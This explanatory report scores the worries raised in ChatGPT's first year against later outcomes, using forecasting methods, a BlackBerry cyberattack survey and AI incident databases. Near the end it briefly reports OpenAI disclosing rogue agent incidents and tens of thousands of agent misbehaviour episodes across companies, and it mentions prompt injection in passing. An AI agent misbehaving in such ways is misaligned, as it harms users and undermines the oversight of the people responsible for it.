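# The Worries of ChatGPT's First Year, Scored Against What Happened

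## What people feared when ChatGPT appeared

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It writes replies to questions and instructions that users type in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text. Large language models are one kind of generative AI, AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. During the chatbot's first year, teachers, police agencies, economists and regulators warned that it would erode privacy, spread plagiarism and misinformation, help criminals and destroy jobs.

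### The software of November 2022

OpenAI had been building such models for years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, trace the line from GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), through GPT-2 with 1.5 billion to GPT-3 with 175 billion. All of them predict the next word from the words before it. Formally, a language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words by multiplying the probability of each word given its predecessors:

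p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

ChatGPT writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. The formula for how likely each word is has no term for truth, so a false sentence that reads well can get a higher probability than a clumsy true one. Much of the early worry about misinformation came from this.

OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model in the GPT-3.5 series, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies. Over several rounds, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

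In one example of ChatGPT's improvement over OpenAI's earlier model InstructGPT, the company asked both about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

The launch post also listed ChatGPT's faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It could fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, and it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. It would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. OpenAI did not expect to fix the false answers quickly, because its training process had no source of truth and because a more cautious model refused questions it could have answered correctly.

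The first version also had no live access to the internet, and its training data stopped at September 2021, as *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) notes. It handled only text, and it could draft an email but not send it.

### How fast it spread

OpenAI offered ChatGPT free, as a "research preview". It reached a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). The investment bank UBS, using Similarweb web-traffic data, estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Hu 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023), a note from the Washington think tank ITIF.

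Use has kept growing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately men, but the gap has since narrowed dramatically, and growth has been faster in poorer countries. OpenAI reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced more than a billion active users at the end of July, as CTV News reported. By 29 September it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

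The comparison is rough because the early figure is an outside estimate of monthly users, while the later ones are the company's own and mostly weekly. It probably understates the growth, since anyone who uses a product weekly also counts as a monthly user. Scale matters for every worry on the list, because a harm that affects one user in a million would have affected about a hundred people in January 2023 and would affect 1,200 now.

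### A year of alarm

Schools were the first to act. The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and in early January New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, barred it from school devices and networks. New York lifted the ban in May, but by then the debate had spread well beyond schools.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, to paying users. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories would not agree. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would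 audit. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did tens of thousands of others.

The signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and whether people should automate away all jobs. Their larger fear was of systems that nobody could understand or control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days that talk of superhuman minds drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale. No major laboratory announced a pause.

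At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off access in the country. The block, the first by a Western regulator, lasted about four weeks. The authority's demands included a fuller privacy policy that people could read before they registered.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make the new systems possible, said he wanted to speak freely about their dangers. He worried in the short run about fake content and lost jobs, and in the longer run about machines more intelligent than people. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before Congress for the first time, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice read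 words written by ChatGPT. Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful models.

Two weeks later Altman, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments took up the issue over the rest of the year. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and in the same week Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. European Union negotiators agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December.

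### Five worries and who held them

Data protection regulators and the lawyers who deal with them worried about privacy. OpenAI had trained its models on text that people had put online for other purposes, and users were now typing confidential material into the chat box.

Teachers and university staff feared plagiarism, since a student could get a passable essay in seconds and a marker had no reliable way to detect it. A longer-term worry was that students who had ChatGPT write for them would never learn to write themselves.

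Propaganda researchers and many journalists expected misinformation to become cheap to produce in any style and quantity. They also worried about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Deepfakes were made with software other than ChatGPT.

Police agencies and security companies warned about crime. They worried mostly that someone who wrote poor English or could not program might now get a fluent scam message or malicious code on request.

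Economists, including some at investment banks and OpenAI, estimated how much of each occupation's work the software could do. Hollywood screenwriters, who were on strike from May to September 2023, demanded limits on AI, among other things.

People tended to fear the harms they would have to deal with in their own work, so any list of early worries depends a good deal on who wrote it. That is no reason to discount the worries, because a teacher, for example, knows more about essays than an AI researcher does.

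### What the early studies counted

The most careful count comes from Baldassarre, Fernández Nieto and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Impact of Generative AI*. They searched Google for blog posts and news articles from late November 2022 to 22 February 2023, then Google Scholar for academic work until 19 May. Two researchers independently selected documents from the 1,316 results, and a third settled disagreements, which left 71. The team then labelled each passage that named a benefit, a harm or an open question.

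| Label | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Bias | 39 |
| Disinformation | 25 |
| Benefits for education | 22 |
| Privacy | 21 |
| Need for appropriate regulation | 20 |
| Discrimination | 18 |
| Unfair use of data in the model | 18 |
| Benefits for customer service | 17 |
| Inaccurate answers | 17 |
| Benefits for content creation | 15 |

Bias was by far the most common concern, but it is not among the five popular worries. People feared that a model trained on sexist and racist text would reproduce those biases, and that banks or other institutions would then build them into their decisions. Disinformation and privacy also rank high. Job loss is not in the top ten, though Baldassarre and colleagues cite thirteen documents that raise it. Plagiarism appears mainly as a caveat to the benefits for education. The count includes only one occurrence each of the risk that the model might lead people into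 extremist positions and of its vulnerability to injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

This ranking depends on its search terms, which included "ethics", "human rights" and "social concerns" but nothing about crime or employment. A search for ethics will also turn up a lot of writing about bias. Because the ranking counts mentions, a concern that many authors repeat in passing will outrank one that a few argue at length. Neither the number of mentions nor the length of the argument measures how likely the harm was.

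*Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) sorted tweets from December 2022 to June 2023 by topic and put 7,994 under education, 6,817 under search engines, 5,726 under marketing and 5,139 under cybersecurity. These counts may include enthusiastic tweets as well as worried ones. The topic boundaries are also loose; for example, the sample tweet for cybersecurity calls ChatGPT a threat to privacy.

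Discussion of ChatGPT also changed after people had used it for a while. On r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, the share of discussion about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) grew eightfold, while talk of marketing uses fell by about half, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Users there also wrote at length about using ChatGPT as a therapist or companion, which none of the five worries covers.

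### The calmer voices

Many people were not alarmed. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (2023) describes a study by Haque and colleagues of 10,732 tweets from early users, most of whom were pleased with what the chatbot did for programming and creative work. Only a few raised concerns about misuse. Early adopters tend to like new technology, so this is weak evidence about the wider public.

Commentators who were calm about ChatGPT usually had a low opinion of it. *ChatGPT has a devastating sense of humour*, a column in Deccan Herald, granted that the chatbot might feed viral misinformation or help students cheat, but judged its potential for harm and good "at least for now, quite limited". Specialists were often even less impressed. The education company DeepLearning.AI summed up its view in the title of a news item, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. An essay in Communications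 of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, described ChatGPT as not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and prone to all the same kinds of mistakes.

That essay first appeared in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this kind of AI. Marcus also signed the letter calling for a pause and argued for regulation at the Senate hearing, where he sat beside Altman. These positions are consistent, because someone can think a system unintelligent and still expect it to do damage, and an unreliable program with 100 million users is arguably a worry because it is unreliable. So the early debate included at least two separate disagreements, one over how capable the software was and the other over how much harm software of that capability could do.

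### The tools have changed since

The first of those disagreements was about a version of ChatGPT that no longer exists. The *Deccan Herald* column was right to add "at least for now". In 2022 ChatGPT could write a letter asking a shop for a refund. In December 2026 OpenAI sells ordinary subscribers assistants that notice when a recent purchase has dropped in price, check the shop's policy and start the refund request once the owner approves (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). These assistants are agents, AI systems that take actions by themselves over many steps, such as running code or using websites. In September Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "AI research intern" (Constantin 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*).

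The tools of 2026 are far stronger than anything the first commentators had seen, so a worry that was wrong about 2023 can be right about 2026. A sceptic who wrote in January 2023 that ChatGPT was too clumsy to help a competent hacker may have been right about the software of that month, but that judgment doesn't carry over to an agent that runs code for hours. Equally, a wave of AI-assisted crime in 2026 does not vindicate someone who expected it by the summer of 2023.

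## How a fear becomes a claim that can be scored

Most of the worries of 2023 were worded in a way that nobody could later mark right or wrong. For example, the signatories of the March open letter asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, which is a question about what to allow rather than a prediction. Even a prediction of a flood could not be scored without a threshold for how much propaganda counts as a flood and a date by which it would happen.

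To be scored, a claim needs a measurable quantity, a threshold, a date and a source to check it against. The fear of a flood of AI-generated falsehoods could become the claim that, by the end of 2024, AI would account for at least a tenth of the false stories in a named fact-checking database. The signatories specified none of these details, so anyone who adds them is partly scoring their own version of the worry.

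To check whether a question is clear enough to score, *'Operationalizable' questions* recommends a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The test is whether a genuine clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. A prompt printed in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar test, which is whether ten people who look at the question and the source will broadly agree on the outcome. Often a single verb makes a question ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean the robotaxi company's press release, a testing permit or a first paying passenger, which come months apart.

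A precisely worded question can still settle the wrong way. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article from the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question settled as "no".

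The procedure for each worry runs as follows.

1. Take the worry in its author's own words, from the original page and not from the news coverage.
2. Name the quantity, threshold, date and source. Use the author's where they exist, and say so where something else has to stand in.
3. Find the outcome.
4. Judge four points separately: whether the harm happened, whether it was as large as people said, whether it came when they said, and whether AI was the cause.

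The four points need separate answers because a harm can be real, be large and happen when predicted, yet have nothing to do with AI. Attribution, which means showing that AI caused the harm, is usually the hardest of the four.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Came true | The harm happened at about the size and time people said, and AI was a real cause |
| Came true late | The same, but after the date people gave |
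| Came true on a smaller scale | The harm happened and AI contributed, but it fell well short of what people feared |
| Faded | Good evidence shows that the harm did not arrive, or that it arrived and went away |
| Unsettled | Nobody measured the harm well enough, or AI's part in it is still unclear |

A worry that came true late and on a smaller scale than feared gets the verdict "on a smaller scale", with a note of the delay. A worry also gets the label "overtaken" if a different harm proved more serious or more urgent. This label goes alongside the verdict, since a worry can come true and still matter less than something nobody had listed.

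*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to grade 105 predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil on a similar scale, from true through "cannot decide" to false. Its instructions were strict about dates, so "a major pandemic in 2018" should count as false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would pass. The scale above instead has a separate verdict for events that came later than predicted, because a warning that was a year or two early may still have been worth heeding.

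Any such scale involves judgement. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model grade Isaac Asimov's predictions on a rubric that human scorers had already used, with two points for right, one for a near miss and none for wrong. The model and the humans gave the same score on seven of the ten predictions they both graded. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a careful reader could dispute a fair number of the verdicts on ChatGPT as well.

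### Scoring a probability

Some forecasters gave numbers, and for those there is a better tool. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for having no idea. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

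The formula comes from the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the chance of rain is q but announces p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and its slope as p changes is 2(p − q). The slope is zero only when p equals q, so honesty gets the best expected score.

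Brier's own version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2, double those used here. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. A score therefore needs a comparison, and the natural one is the score of someone who knows only how often the event usually happens. That comparison was hardly available for the worries about ChatGPT, because the software was new and nobody knew a usual rate.

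### BlackBerry's survey

One early warning included a number, a date and something close to a threshold. In January 2023 the polling company OnePoll surveyed 1,500 IT decision makers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia for BlackBerry, a former phone maker that by then sold security software. According to BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), 51% expected a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year, and according to its blog post *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent*, 78% expected one within two years.

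The majority was small, and among the 500 British respondents the one-year figure was 48%, Information Security Buzz reported. BlackBerry was also selling security products, and its press release ended with an invitation to read about its "AI-driven cybersecurity solutions".

There are two ways to turn these percentages into Brier scores. One treats the respondents as a single forecaster who gives a probability of 51%. The other treats each yes or no answer as a forecast of 100% or 0% and averages the scores.

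| Forecast | Score if no such attack came | Score if one came |
|---|---|---|
| One year, pooled 51% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| One year, average of yes-or-no answers | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Two years, pooled 78% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Two years, average of yes-or-no answers | 0.78 | 0.22 |

If no attack came, everyone who said yes scores 1 and everyone who said no scores 0, so the average score is the share who said yes, 0.51. A pooled forecast of 0.51 scores 0.51 squared, or 0.26. If p is the share who said yes, the pooled score is lower, and so better, by p(1 − p) whether or not an attack came. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself", and this arithmetic supports the advice not to be more certain than your skill allows.

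The table also shows that the famous 51% majority, treated as a pooled forecast, scores almost the same whether or not the attack came, and almost the same as a 50% guess. The two-year figure is a bolder forecast because its score is twelve times worse for one outcome than for the other.

This is more an illustration than a fair score, because a share of people is not a probability. A respondent who ticked "within a year" may have thought it 55% likely or 95% likely. Spicer calls the Brier score inappropriate for predictions made without probabilities, which seems right, so this report gives worries stated only in words a verdict but no numerical score.

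### What "credited" meant

The 78% scores 0.05 if the attack happened and 0.61 if it didn't, and whether it happened depends on the words "credited to". News outlets changed them at once. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT-powered cyberattacks expected, report says* (2023) had the chatbot "behind" a successful hack, and Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Leaders Reveal Cyber Fears Around ChatGPT* put it "at the heart of" one. Digital Trends' *Experts fear ChatGPT will soon be used in devastating cyberattacks* made it "responsible for" the attack and added "devastating" in the headline. These are claims about cause, whereas "credited to" requires only that somebody publicly gives ChatGPT the credit, even mistakenly. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, asks in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* that a question's title match the conditions that settle it, for this sort of reason.

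A public attribution came just within the first year. On 20 November 2023 a company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, told police that ransomware had locked its servers and that the attackers wanted 20,000 Tether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $20,000. Police arrested four people, who admitted writing the ransomware and using ChatGPT to optimise it, according to Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023). Pandaily's *Hangzhou Cracks Major Ransomware Case* traces the detail to the city's Public Security Bureau on 28 December. That date falls "within the year", the phrase in a summary line of BlackBerry's press release, even if the phrase meant the calendar year. Feng, in *ChatGPT-aided ransomware in China results in four arrests*, called it the first such case in the country.

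All four suspects had network security qualifications and had worked for large internet companies. They also scanned for weaknesses, broke in and planted the program. It is hard to believe they needed a chatbot.

At the one-year mark, on 14 February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave the groups only "limited, incremental" help. Its partner Microsoft reported in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it had found no significant attacks using the models that the two companies monitored closely. So attackers were using ChatGPT, as 71% of BlackBerry's respondents had suspected, but neither company attributed an attack to it.

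The next year added little evidence. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) reported no meaningful breakthroughs in attackers' ability to create new malware. It described one group, CyberAv3ngers, that had carried out real attacks, including one on a Pennsylvania water authority, and had asked ChatGPT for things like default passwords, but OpenAI did not tie the attacks to the chatbot. HP Wolf Security (2024) found a malware campaign that generative AI had "highly likely" helped to write. Its researchers inferred this from the structure, comments and naming in the code, which points to AI in general and not to ChatGPT. The Peninsula's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), an AFP story, described a case much closer to what people had feared in 2023, in which three boys aged 14 to 16 were accused of using ChatGPT to hack a mobile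 network. It was published on 27 February 2025, weeks after the two years had ended.

On the loosest reading, the survey's forecast came true days before its deadline, and the 78% scores 0.05. If "credited" means that ChatGPT made the attack possible, none of the attributions public by early 2025 qualifies, and the score is 0.61. The respondents' top two worries help to choose between the readings. They were more convincing phishing emails and help for less experienced hackers, and the Hangzhou case, which involved four trained professionals, shows neither. The forecast came true on time but on a smaller scale, with ChatGPT as a minor tool. Scoring the wider worry about crime takes far more evidence than one survey question.

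### What distorts a score

Vague wording is the most common problem, and "credited" is a mild example. A contributor to *Systematizing Epistemics*, a discussion of how to settle forecasts, argues that when a claim is ambiguous, its author's intent should guide the answer. This report follows that rule, but where two readings give different results, it includes both.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, once you know an outcome, that it was predictable all along. Most of BlackBerry's respondents were thinking about emails, but they can look prescient about malware now. By November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) was reporting malware that used AI to change its behaviour in the middle of an attack. Nobody scoring in December 2026 can forget what has happened since, so the best defence is to take the threshold from the forecaster's own words and look up what sceptics were writing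 in the same month. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told Infosecurity Magazine in response to the survey that ChatGPT could write malware, "but not good malware, at least not yet", which was about right for the next two years.

Missing denominators make a harm look bigger or smaller than it is. Microsoft tracked more than 300 hacking groups and profiled five that used AI. It picked those five to illustrate techniques, so the figures don't show that fewer than 2% of the groups used AI. A count of incidents without a total can show that a harm happened, but it leaves claims about the harm's size unresolved.

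Warnings can prevent the harm they describe. In the BlackBerry survey, 82% of respondents were already planning defences against AI-assisted attacks, so if few attacks had followed, the warning could have been wrong or it could have worked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Hardly anyone in 2023 specified which assumption they were making. Because "we prevented it" can also excuse a bad forecast, we credit the warning only if there is evidence that somebody took a countermeasure and, ideally, that a place without it fared worse. If a serious countermeasure existed but there is nothing to compare it with, we score a harm that failed to appear as unsettled, not faded.

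The date of scoring can decide the result. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in 2025 that up to January of that year her group had seen attackers use Google's Gemini model mostly for productivity gains, and that they had since begun experimenting with new AI-enabled malware. Anyone who scored the fear of AI malware in January would have called it overblown. It also takes time to attribute an attack. The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* concerns a November 2025 attack that cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions. Police first arrested the suspect, who had allegedly written the program with ChatGPT, the following June. A worry with a date therefore gets two scores, one at that date and one in December 2026, and "late" measures the gap between them. A worry without a date gets only the second score, and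 no credit or blame for timing.

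## What incident databases count and what they miss

One place to look for outcomes is an incident database, a public collection of reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative edits the AI Incident Database by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which scans the world's news automatically. MIT researchers run a tracker that uses a language model to label entries from the AI Incident Database. All three depend mainly on the press, so they usually miss harms that nobody wrote about.

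### From news report to numbered entry

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for cases themselves. Most reports are news articles. The editors file all reports of the same event under one incident ID, so an event counts once no matter how many newspapers cover it. The idea comes partly from the CVE Program in computer security, which gives each known software flaw a number that everybody can cite, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The database then held over 750 incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident.

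Editors collect and annotate reports for the AI Incident Database by hand. By January 2026 they had processed more than 5,000, on what *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) calls "a tight budget". The number of entries therefore depends partly on how much time they have.

Incident IDs are useful for referring to events but much less useful for measuring harm, because each event gets one ID whatever its size. In November 2026 the database had one ID for a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and hurt nobody, and one for a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

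### Rising counts

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). By October, the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, lists its new IDs every three months in posts titled *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton (2025) listed 101 for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) listed 108 for the following quarter. The May 2026 roundup listed 109, and the August 2026 roundup, which covers May to July, listed 148. By mid-November the IDs had reached at least 1828, so the editors had added about 210 more in three and a half months.

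Those are the months in which editors created the entries, and the harm often happened much earlier. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, only 56 have an incident date in those three months. Another 35 date from earlier in 2026, 53 date from before 2026, going back to 2020, and four have no date. Editors keep adding old cases as they find them, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past years' totals may change. A total for 2023 quoted in early 2024 was probably too low, as any total for 2026 probably is now.

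Atherton also told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media attention to AI. A journalist who would have written "scammers used a fake video" in 2021 is more likely today to ask whether AI was involved.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor has no editor choosing cases. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps.

1. Event Registry, a news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD takes the events with AI tags, about 1,000 a day.
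2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models then label the individual articles from their text. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes the articles' label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and tags from three of the articles.
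5. Software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

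The phrase "could plausibly" covers a lot. Of sixteen entries dated 24 November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, half were hazards. They included a Greek company's plan for a defence subsidiary, a New York law against chatbot toys, a study of which French office jobs AI might threaten, and a London protest against advanced AI, which the model classified under "Real estate". The monitor then had about 19,349 entries, but that is not a number of harms, because it includes protests and business plans.

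The count could also include a long trial several times, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. The method changed in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older entries to match, so comparisons across that date are risky. The daily average is unclear too, since the methodology page gives both about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards.

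### Counts against shares

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and some declined. A theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. If the total doubles and a theme falls from 20% to 15% of it, the theme's count rises by half.

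In January, the OECD told the AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, that the number of reported incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable (OECD, 2026). By late November, the monitor's front page described incidents as having "gone down as a share of all AI news". By these measures, much of the rise in reported incidents comes from growth in news about AI.

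This doesn't show that AI became safer. Product launches and stock offerings also make AI news, so a busy month for either lowers the share even if the number of scams stays the same. A true rate of harm would divide harm by use. Booth found that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022, the fastest growth of any category. ChatGPT's user base grew at least ninefold between January 2023 and February 2026. Reports of malicious use per user may therefore not have risen, although this comparison is crude because scammers use plenty of software besides ChatGPT.

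### MIT's labels

The AI Incident Database covers both self-driving cars and chatbots, and has no comprehensive system for classifying incidents. MIT's tracker uses a language model to read the press reports on each incident and apply five sets of labels, which cover the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the broad category of risk, and the narrower category within it.

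MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of these labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately labelled ten incidents, then agreed on a joint answer, and the team compared eight models with that answer. For severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Here D_observed is the average squared distance between two raters' scores, and D_chance is the average expected if the same scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31, so their average squared distance was only 31% smaller than expected by chance.

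Several models matched or beat that low figure. The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five sets of labels, but it was tested on the same ten incidents the team had used to improve them. MIT plans a larger test with separate cases. Until then, claims that AI incidents are becoming more or less severe deserve little weight.

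The labels still help show what the database contains. The largest category on MIT's charts is malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The charts also show that people caused about half of all incidents on purpose. Booth, using the same tool, found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. But the malicious-actor category, which grew most, includes people who use AI to spread disinformation. A false story can count under either heading depending on whether someone meant to deceive, so a reader who checks only "misinformation" could wrongly conclude that the worry was fading.

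### One quarter's entries

Atherton sorted the 148 entries from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The last column of the table matches each group to the closest of the five popular worries of 2023.

| Group | Entries | Share | Closest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% | Crime |
| Influence operations | 25 | 17% | Misinformation |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 13% | None |
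| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% | None |
| Sexual imagery | 12 | 8% | None |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% | Privacy, loosely |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 | 7% | None |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% | Crime, in part |
| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 | 5% | None |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% | Jobs, in part |

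Nearly half of the entries, 68 of 148, are in groups that match none of the five worries. Sexual imagery arguably belongs with the fear of deepfakes, but people who worried about deepfakes as misinformation were mostly thinking of politics.

The entries also match the 2023 worries less closely than the table suggests. Most of the twelve privacy entries are about fake pictures and imitated voices, such as an invented photograph of a school fire, rather than the training data and chats that worried regulators. The closest entry to the regulators' worry, in which engineers allegedly ran Indian students' data through Google's Gemini, is listed under the public sector. Only one of the five economic entries is about software allegedly replacing workers. None of the 148 entries is about a student handing in an essay that ChatGPT wrote.

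Of the 25 influence operations in the second row, 14 are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, so the row doesn't show that influence operations make up about a sixth of AI harm. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then collected older cases that foreign media had ignored. Without that search, the batch would have had 11 influence operations, about 8% of the total, and the group would have ranked joint sixth instead of second.

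Atherton warns in the roundup that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a country. The search was still worth doing, because the Kosovo videos are real cases and suggest how much is probably missing from countries whose newspapers nobody at the database has searched this way. Atherton had searched Balkan news in a similar way earlier in the year.

The same caution applies to changes between quarters. The share of entries involving physical systems nearly doubled, from 7 of 109 in the February to April batch to 18 of 148 in the next. Robots may have caused more accidents, but the increase may also reflect the editors' focus, since Atherton lists autonomous vehicles among the subjects they had concentrated on.

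### What never becomes an entry

Some harms happen inside companies, where journalists can't see them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more cases of its agents misbehaving. It rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A few weeks earlier, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of tens of thousands or more such incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The corresponding group in the database had 11 entries in three months, a smaller share than in the previous quarter.

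These figures measure different things, since many of the companies' episodes would not qualify as incidents. But the gap is wide enough to make the database an unreliable guide to how often agents misbehave. New laws will help only a little, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities.

Other harms are too common to list. Reporters might write about the first voice-cloning scam, and perhaps the hundredth, but not the hundred-thousandth. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the American standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) summed up the problem of misuse in the heading "We are approaching an infinity". As a harm becomes routine, its entries can level off while the number of victims keeps growing.

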